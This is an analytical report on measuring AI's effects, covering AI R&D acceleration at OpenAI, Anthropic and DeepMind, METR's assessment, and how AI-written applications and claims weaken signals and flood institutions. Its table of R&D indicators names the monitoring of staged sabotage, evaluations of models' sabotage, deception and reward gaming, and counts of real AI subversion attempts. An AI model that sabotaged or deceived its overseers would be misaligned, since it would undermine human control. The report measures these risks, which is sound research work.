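### Asking the people who do the work

Surveys cost much less than trials, but they rely on respondents' memory to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Even the developers in METR's 2025 trial, who had just worked both with and without AI, thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

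METR (2026) raised this problem in May, in its review of an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This question makes people weigh AI against something they value, so the answer is harder to inflate than a claim to be "twice as fast". But the trade was hypothetical, so respondents could choose it without losing any colleagues.

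### Whether a maintainer accepts the change

The people responsible for a software project, called maintainers, read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the program. They reject even working changes that duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions or will be hard to repair later. In a note from March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests.

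*FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. If that rate held in a real project, the maintainer would reject about half the changes. The merge rate is the "share correct" term in the formula for the cost of a checked output.

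FrontierCode is still a test, because it predicts whether a maintainer would accept a change instead of recording a real decision. A company could measure the share of changes that maintainers accept in its own projects. But that share can rise because maintainers review less carefully, so the company should also count how many merged changes its staff later repair or remove. Neither measure shows whether anyone needed the changes.

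### Fourteen indicators for AI research

Much of the newest field evidence comes from AI research, where AI companies use their own agents heavily and keep detailed records. The stakes are high because AI that speeds up AI research could speed up its own improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes disagreement over what the growing use of AI in research means. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, and others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

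In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 indicators that could help settle the disagreement. Some track how much AI research is automated, and others how fast AI is progressing or whether people can still oversee the work.

| Source of data | Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Research evaluations | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing an idea to test |
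| | Team comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI |
| | Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's monitoring catches |
| | Misalignment evaluations | How prone models are to sabotage, deception or gaming their rewards |
| | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views | AI use and productivity gains, as researchers report them |
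| | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as what to train and what to release |
| Operations | Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from time-tracking software |
| | Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-made outputs with defects, at each level of oversight |
| | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research |
| Organisation | Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread of their performance |
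| | Compute use | How computing power divides among research activities |
| | Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending |
| | Permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval |

Much of the list helps measure what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to review and by leaving fewer people who know the code well enough to review it. It can also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored more constantly than people might accept. Oversight capacity resembles an institution's verification capacity, but a company that has it may leave it unused to save time or money.

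The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap directly. If 2% of closely reviewed outputs have defects, against 6% of those that people barely looked at, review seems to catch many defects. But a sensible company sends its riskiest changes to its strictest reviewers, so closely reviewed work could show more defects than the rest even if the review is excellent. A company could avoid this bias by giving a random sample of outputs extra review.

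Other indicators can change for reasons unrelated to automation. The capital share rises when agents replace researchers, but also when chips become more expensive. Headcount should fall as AI takes over, but a company may want to hire more researchers if they have become more productive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. They would worry, for example, if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased.

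Companies can track headcount, compute use and capital share fairly easily, while retrospectives take the most effort. The figures that companies can most easily publish are therefore the least useful for judging whether the work is good.

### What OpenAI's task logs show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) groups several figures of this kind into inputs, such as the use of agents and the researchers' own time, the research process, and outputs, which include lines of code, experiments and a capability index. The most quoted figures come from logs of what researchers asked agents to do and how it turned out. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

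Logs cover more real assignments than any trial could, but researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Results also vary by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If researchers delegated equal numbers of the two, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If they learned to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the same agents would succeed 65.5% of the time.

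A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If there were only these two kinds of work, monitoring would have to grow from none of the tasks to about two-fifths of them to raise the average from roughly 23% to 46%. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would make the measured improvement smaller than the real one. The agents almost certainly got better, but the logs aren't enough to determine by how much.

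Success rates also depend on how success is defined. The Rundown AI pointed out that the success charts in an earlier set of OpenAI figures, published in September, excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, such a chart shows a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that set also needed human intervention, so a success didn't necessarily free the researcher to do something else.

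Researchers' measured use of agents has grown even faster than success rates. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If OpenAI counted both figures the same way, agent time grew by more than 80% in about two months. But time spent on a failed task adds as much to this total as time spent on a successful one.

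The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. METR used a rate of $150 an hour for skilled programmers in its speedrun study. At that rate, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of work, or two working days. A customer paying list prices would need the agents to do that much skilled work every day to break even. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, so it would break even with less work.

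OpenAI doesn't treat these figures as measures of progress, and wrote in its September report that the overall pace probably wouldn't keep up with them because research has many potential bottlenecks. Experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025, but the supply of computing power had also grown, which allows more experiments with or without agents. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

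Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% and 46% figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic has.

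### Has AI research sped up?

None of these records shows whether AI is improving faster because AI helps to build it, which is what most people want to know. One way to find out is to compare a company's current rate of progress with its past rate, and then rule out other causes of any speedup.

Google DeepMind measured AI's effect on its own work in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement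 (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

A measured index is better evidence than a general remark in an interview, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Kavukcuoglu may have had later models in mind. Ideas may also be getting harder to find, with AI's help making up for the added difficulty. AI would then matter a great deal even though the index kept rising at the same rate as before.

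The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR received free tokens but took no payment.

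METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The central measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

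The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced research abilities for internal use.

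### What Anthropic redacted

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, a pace of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Readers can't check how METR arrived at 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need these data to tell whether AI caused the faster progress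 or just coincided with it.

The public evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic's index has very probably risen faster than before, and METR published an estimate and an interval for it. The claim that AI caused most of the rise has weaker support: it is the opinion of well-informed evaluators with no payment at stake. Their opinion deserves some weight, but even seeing the hidden data would not have settled the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Headlines tended to drop such qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks.

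The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. The company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the speed-up has reached two, so deciding whether the threshold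 has been crossed depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the data.

### Hours saved, work produced, progress made

Researchers can save time without producing more, and a laboratory may not learn much more even when its output rises. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reported in *AI in Science* that 637 British and American scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

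If the seven hours came out of a 40-hour week and went into more of the same work, output could rise by about 21%. Whether it does depends on what limits the work. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a week and has the equipment to test eight, so its backlog grows by two a week. AI then helps it think of 20 and, by speeding up analysis, test nine. It now produces twice as many hypotheses and 12.5% more results, and its backlog grows by 11 a week. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

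A growing backlog needn't be a bad sign, since a laboratory with 20 ideas can test the nine most promising. That helps only if someone can identify them, and OpenAI's researchers found that their agents lacked this kind of judgement. The survey also relies on memory, which can be unreliable. The answers about backlogs are probably more trustworthy than those about hours, because scientists can see their backlog but have to imagine a week without AI.

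In AI research, the gap between faster work and faster progress may be very large. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become if AI doubled the company's rate of progress. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the redacted material. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a month. To double the total from two to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and assumes that methods must improve two to three times as fast.

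Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, which gives a simple formula:

rate of new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI doesn't increase computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Each new method also tends to be harder to find than the last, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the boost must now be about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

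The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, tripling the rate would take only a 4.8-fold boost, and with 0.3 it would take a 39-fold boost. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models give them a boost of about 12-fold, which is close to the tenfold figure, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial are a reason to distrust that estimate. The formula explains how a sincere report of working ten times as fast could fit with an index that rises only twice as fast.

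### What national statistics can detect

National productivity statistics are the broadest field measure. They divide a country's output by the hours its people work, so they include every worker, whether AI helps, hinders or makes no difference. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

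The lack of a surge in the productivity statistics doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, and interest rates, trade and the make-up of the workforce also affect productivity. If AI made 5% of all working hours 20% more productive within a year, national productivity would rise by about 1%. A change in any of the other factors could produce or hide a rise of that size. Some of the time saved also doesn't appear in the statistics. If a salaried employee finishes Friday's work on Thursday and takes it easy on Friday, recorded output and hours stay the same.

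Spending on AI can also be mistaken for a benefit of using it. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, partly because companies were investing in AI. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the models inside make anyone more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, the economist Jason Furman estimated that this construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

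Even a large acceleration of AI research could be invisible in national output statistics. Suppose that 20,000 researchers in a workforce of 160 million became ten times as productive, and that an hour of their work had previously added as much to output as an average worker's. National output would rise by about 0.1%. The rest of the effect would appear only once other people used the resulting models in their jobs, and the statistics would not separate it from everything else that had changed by then.

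## Cost as a filter on what institutions receive

The hour it took to write a job application used to help the employer. It discouraged people who had little interest in the job, and it let a careful applicant stand out. When AI cuts that hour to a minute, the change looks like pure gain in productivity statistics, but the employer has to find another way to decide whom to interview. Many other institutions have relied on effort in the same way. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, lists 50 kinds of submission that take much less effort with AI, including grant proposals, patent applications, insurance claims and messages on dating apps.

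### When a costly act is informative

In economics, a signal is an observable feature, such as a degree or a tailored letter, that a reader uses to infer a quality they can't see directly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a signal can work even if it has no value of its own. In the standard version of the model, which *Signaling to Experts* summarises, education is pure waste, but it still identifies productive workers. Studying is harder for less productive workers, so only the productive ones find the higher wage worth the effort.

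A costly act separates strong candidates from weak ones only if it costs the weak ones more or benefits them less. If the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, then everyone makes the same choice, however high the cost, and the employer learns nothing.

Suppose that being taken for a strong candidate is worth £100, and that preparing a work sample costs a strong candidate £10 of effort and a weak one £20. If an employer asks for five samples, weak candidates would spend the whole £100 and gain nothing, while strong candidates would spend £50 and gain £50. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a sample to £4 for strong candidates and £5 for weak ones. Weak candidates can now send five samples for £25, so the employer has to ask for 20 to deter them. Strong candidates then spend £80 instead of £50, even though each sample is cheaper, and the employer has four times as many samples to read.

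*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) derives a general version of this result. In its model, AI can leave people worse off overall even when employers still identify every strong candidate, because the extra work outweighs the savings. If standing out takes too much work, strong candidates may stop trying, and then everyone sends the same application.

### Who bothers to file

A claim form takes about as long to fill in whether the claim is strong or weak. The form can still filter out weak claims, because they are less likely to succeed and so pay less on average. As with the council tax appeal, people file when the chance of success times the benefit exceeds the cost of filing.

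Suppose 1,000 people could claim a £500 payment. A hundred of them have strong claims, each with an 80% chance of success, and 900 have weak claims, each with a 10% chance. Filing is worth £400 on average to someone with a strong claim and £50 to someone with a weak one.

| Cost of filing | Who files | Claims filed | Claims that succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | Strong only | 100 | 80 | 80% |
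| £5 | Everyone | 1,000 | 170 | 17% |

At the lower cost, the office receives ten times as many claims. If each takes two hours to decide, the work rises from 200 hours to 2,000, and the time spent per successful claim rises from 2.5 hours to almost 12. People with strong claims would wait in the same backlog as everyone else.

Yet 90 more claims succeed than before. If those 90 people were entitled to the money, the old cost had kept out more entitled people than it let in. But the 10% chance could also mean that all 900 weak claims are unfounded and the office wrongly accepts a tenth of them, in which case the extra 90 payments would be mistakes costing £45,000. The table would look the same in both cases, so the office would have to re-examine a sample of accepted claims to tell which was true.

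The old cost also kept some people with strong claims from filing. Suppose the form costs most people £200 in time and trouble, but £450 for 30 of the strong claimants, because they read with difficulty or can't take time off work. Those 30 don't file, though about 24 of them would have won. An AI tool that lowers everyone's cost to £5 lets them file.

In this example, the load stays the same while the cost falls from £200 to just above £50, then jumps tenfold. Real claimants vary much more, so the increase would be more gradual. Still, an institution that saw little change when filing first became cheaper can't assume that the next fall in cost will also have little effect.

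### Cover letters after the arrival of an AI tool

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. In April 2023 the site introduced a button that writes a cover letter for a particular job. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the effects using eight months of the site's data, which included about 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs. They measured how tailored a letter was by how much its distinctive words overlapped with those in the job post.

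Before the tool launched, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored than another had a 17% higher chance of winning the job. The tool then made letters more tailored, especially for freelancers who had previously sent generic ones. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Cui and colleagues report that the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) fell by 52%, and that the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

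Freelancers who didn't use the tool also lost out. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but employers had probably become less impressed by tailored letters in general. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than those who hadn't.

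Employers turned to work history instead. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which the site calculates mainly from past reviews, strengthened by 22%. This is sensible for employers, but it makes getting a first job harder for newcomers without reviews.

It is less clear whether the tool helped its users. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to it raised a freelancer's chance of a callback by 5.2%, and that using it for a letter raised the chance by 44%. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the result depends on whether freelancers with and without access would otherwise have followed similar trends. An earlier version of the paper put the gain from using AI at 51%, and Narayanan's list still gives that figure. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but did not increase interview invitations, because it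 mainly improved standard passages that influence recruiters less.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Any extra callbacks for freelancers who used the tool may therefore have meant fewer for others, so even a reliable gain for users wouldn't show that the tool had helped freelancers as a group.

### From employers' reactions to predictive value

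Callbacks show what employers think of a letter, but employers may be wrong. They might have started to ignore tailoring because they had read about ChatGPT, even if better workers were still writing more tailored letters. A more useful measure is the signal's predictive value, which is how much better a reader can predict quality with the signal than without it. Researchers can compare this value before and after the arrival of AI.

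Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants would do a job well. The gap in the last column is a simple measure of how well the letter predicts which ones they are.

| | Good workers among tailored letters | Good workers among generic letters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 180 of 300 (60%) | 220 of 700 (31%) | 29 points |
| After AI | 330 of 800 (41%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 6 points |

The applicants are as good as before, but their letters have lost almost four-fifths of their predictive value.

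Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, come close to measuring this on the same website. They collected 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024 and had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they engaged with the job post. They also checked whether the person hired finished the job with a five-star rating. Before ChatGPT, hired applicants whose proposals scored one standard deviation higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to do so. In the data from after March 2024, there was no link. Even at the top of the 95% interval, the effect of an extra point was less than a third of its earlier size.

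Before ChatGPT, applicants spent only about a minute and a half on average reading the post and writing a proposal. The proposals were still informative, because applicants who spent longer wrote better ones and were also more likely to do the job well. Employers on the site get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so even a small clue was useful to them, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. After AI arrived, time spent still predicted good ratings, but employers can't see how long an applicant spent. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

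The proposals' scores became more spread out with AI, although one might expect it to make all proposals look alike. Employers could still tell a more tailored proposal from a less tailored one, but they could no longer use the difference to predict who would do good work.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the freelance market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they lost work when employers had to choose mostly on price. Average wages fell by 5%. The combined benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, because employers got worse workers but also paid them less.

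Cui and colleagues studied actual outcomes on the site and found no change in wages. This doesn't refute the model, because they covered only the first few months after the launch, when letters still had some influence on callbacks. Galdin and Silbert's model gives a reason to doubt that work history can replace the lost signal, since they estimate that reputation and other characteristics employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

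### Why the loss is hard to measure

Only people who got the job receive ratings, and they aren't typical applicants. An employer who hires someone despite a poor proposal probably has another reason, such as a good conversation. Hired workers with poor proposals are therefore better than most applicants with poor proposals, which makes proposals look less informative than they are. This bias was probably larger before AI, when employers paid more attention to proposals, so the true loss of predictive value may be larger than the measured loss. An employer could avoid the problem by giving a random sample of all applicants the same supervised test and checking how well their proposals predicted the results.

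The website was also changing for other reasons. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the site's tool appeared, and Cui and colleagues have to assume its effect had settled by then. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applicants who had never won a job on the site rose from 71% to 84%. If newcomers' letters had always been less informative, that increase alone would have weakened the link between letters and ratings. However, Cui and colleagues saw the link between letters and callbacks weaken in the first month after the tool's launch, which is some evidence against this explanation.

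Quality is even harder to observe in science. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online by scientists, usually before peer review. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers written with AI. They measured polish by the complexity of the writing, based on sentence and word length, and quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

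More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. They conclude that complex AI-written prose often disguises weak research.

That may be right, but their measure of quality depends on reviewers, who read the same prose. If reviewers recognised AI writing and disliked it, they would have given the most obviously AI-written papers lower scores even if the research was sound. The detector also misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the authors it flags are probably less careful than authors who use AI in general. A stronger test would measure quality by something other than a reader's impression, such as whether other scientists can reproduce the results.

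Complex prose could still be a useful signal to an editor who knew which papers AI had helped to write. It would count in favour of papers written without AI and against those written with it. But editors usually don't know which are which, and across a mix of papers the two effects partly cancel out.

These data are all more than two years old, so they show that a signal can lose its value quickly but not how much value it has today. Predictive value also leaves out people who never applied. In the example of the £500 payment, the success rate fell from 80% to 17%, so filing became a much weaker sign of a strong claim, even though more people got the money.

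### Were the old signals worth keeping?

One reply to these findings is that institutions haven't lost much, because the old signals were weak. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) described employers as relying on "imperfect indicators" of ability. Even before the AI tool, cover-letter tailoring accounted for less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks on Freelancer.com. That figure understates tailoring's usefulness, because callbacks are rare and no single feature could explain much of the variation. But an employer who chose by cover letter alone would often have chosen badly.

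In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested how well people judge such signals when the truth is known. They had 343 people write job applications or business pitches in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people, who had hired or invested in the field, estimated the probability that each writer was an expert.

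The headline result is that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. The 4% is the increase in evaluators' uncertainty. The 9% comes from the logarithm of their squared errors, which gives extra weight to changes in small errors. The average squared error rose by only about 1%, which could easily be chance, so the experiment is weaker evidence that ChatGPT made screening worse than the headline result suggests.

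Half of the pitches came from experts, so an evaluator who ignored the pitches and always answered "50%" would have had an average squared error of 0.25. The evaluators did worse, averaging about 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it. Experts' pitches got slightly higher marks for quality, so the pitches contained some information, but the evaluators were too confident in their guesses.

Another reply is that the old signals were unfair. Polished English is a poor test of a scientist who works in another language. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions produced 43% to 89% more papers after adopting AI, depending on the archive. The increase was 24% to 46% for scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The difference suggests that the effort of writing in English had held some researchers back, though more papers don't necessarily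 mean better science.

Help with writing can also make a signal more accurate. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which an older kind of writing software, which didn't generate text, increased hiring by making résumés clearer. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers used ChatGPT. Among these writers, ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', perhaps because experts knew the English terms of their field and could steer ChatGPT better. Readers learn more from a text when AI mainly helps people who know the subject but write badly, and less when it mainly helps people who don't know the subject.

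The old signals were unfair, which is a good reason not to bring them back. But they have to be compared with the signals that replace them, which may be no fairer. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to past reviews, which newcomers don't have. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would undo some of the benefit to outsiders.

Institutions can also ask for evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. In Vaccari's model, strong candidates have a bigger advantage in such trials than in written applications, so a long enough trial can identify them without any extra writing. A trial would also be fairer to newcomers than a check of past reviews. But each trial needs a supervisor, so an employer with many more applicants than before can offer one to only a small share of them. To choose who gets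 a trial, the employer may well fall back on the letters or the reviews.

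## Counting the load on institutions

An employer with too many applicants can stop reading applications, but a court or benefits office usually has to decide every case. Extra submissions therefore appear in its records as completed or pending cases. An analyst can use those records to show that the load has grown, but to call the growth agentic flooding, the analyst also has to show that AI caused it and that it strains the service.

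### Six indicators of load

| Indicator | What it counts | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Requests received in a period | New rules on who may apply, or a recession |
| Length per submission | Words or pages in a request | Attachments and copied text that staff can skip |
| Backlog | Requests still waiting for a decision | Staff cuts |
| Time to decision | Days from receipt to decision | Leaving out cases that are still open |
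| Success rate | Share of decided requests that the institution grants | Stricter or more lenient staff |
| Cost per decision | Staff time and money per decided request | Less careful checking |

Backlog is the indicator most likely to surprise an institution. Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a week and receives 90. If arrivals rise by a third, to 120, the backlog grows by 20 cases a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. Somebody who applies then will wait more than ten weeks. If arrivals fall back to 90, the office can clear only ten old cases a week, so the backlog will last another two years.

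A backlog can also come from lost capacity. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) mentions an earlier report of a backlog of 16,000 complaints at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American agency that handles complaints about banks and lenders. The acting director had issued a stop-work order and the administration was trying to fire nearly all of the agency's employees, so AI isn't needed to explain the backlog.

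A subtler problem with time to decision is that averages for recent cases leave out the slow ones that haven't finished. Shah and Levy (2026) give an example in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. Suppose half of all lawsuits take six months and half take 18, for an average of a year. Among lawsuits filed nine months ago, only the quick ones have finished, so the average for finished cases is six months and the court appears to have doubled its speed. To avoid this, Shah and Levy measure the share of cases that end within 180 days, and include only cases filed at least 180 days before their data stop.

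Cost per decision is more useful when combined with the success rate. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data transfer program, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports had described real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours. Even at half an hour each, that is 1.5 to 2 hours of work per report, or 30 to 40 hours per real vulnerability. If half the reports had been real, the same checking would have taken 3 to 4 hours per vulnerability.

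### Eighty-four suspected floods

Schmitz and colleagues ran the broadest search for flooding so far, covering 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and immigration. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that might be affected. They then used further model calls to gather and criticise evidence on these candidates, and a person made the final decision on each case.

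A service had to meet three criteria to enter the dataset:

1. There is a plausible and specific way in which AI could make requests to the service cheaper.
2. Requests have changed in a way that fits this mechanism, according to official statements or another good source.
3. The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributes the change to AI.

Fewer than one in 25 candidates met all three requirements, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. The requirement that somebody publicly attribute the change to AI excluded the most candidates. Government officials made that attribution in 58 cases (69%), and only outside sources made it in the other 26. Courts and legal services make up the largest group, with 19 cases. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

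In 87% of the cases, a person uses a language model to write legally sophisticated text with little effort and handles the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents that work through government websites on their own. Requests became more numerous in 60% of the cases and more complex in 90%, and half showed both changes.

The 90% may partly reflect what officials can notice. A 40-page letter in the style of a chatbot is easy to spot, but a short online form looks the same whether an agent or a person filled it in. Officials would see only that more forms had arrived, and they might attribute the increase to the economy or a change in the rules.

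The dataset also can't show how common flooding is. It leaves out every flooded service whose staff never mentioned AI in public, so 84 out of 2,288 is not a rate. It has no estimate of how much AI contributed to the flooding. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly volume figures, and some services began receiving more requests before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would need officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But the mistakes might not be independent, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and an agency with a growing backlog has a reason to blame an outside cause rather than a shortage it created. The cases are good evidence that AI-written requests now reach many kinds of public service, but weaker evidence that AI explains the size of any particular surge.

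### Grading volume and cause separately

Narayanan grades the evidence in his list of 50 kinds of submission with one to three stars. Three stars mean the evidence names an institution and gives a number that readers can check, from a primary source or close to one. Two stars mean solid corroboration, and one star means the evidence is real but thin, dated, second-hand or from an interested party. A warning sign marks claims that are unverified, contested or made by an interested party. The stars reflect importance and relevance as well as reliability.

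The top item for personalised cold emails on Narayanan's list is a finding that AI generated 51% of spam by April 2025, which academic work at Columbia University supports. A blog post near the bottom gives precise figures for the cost of AI-written and human-written emails, but none of them could be traced to an original source.

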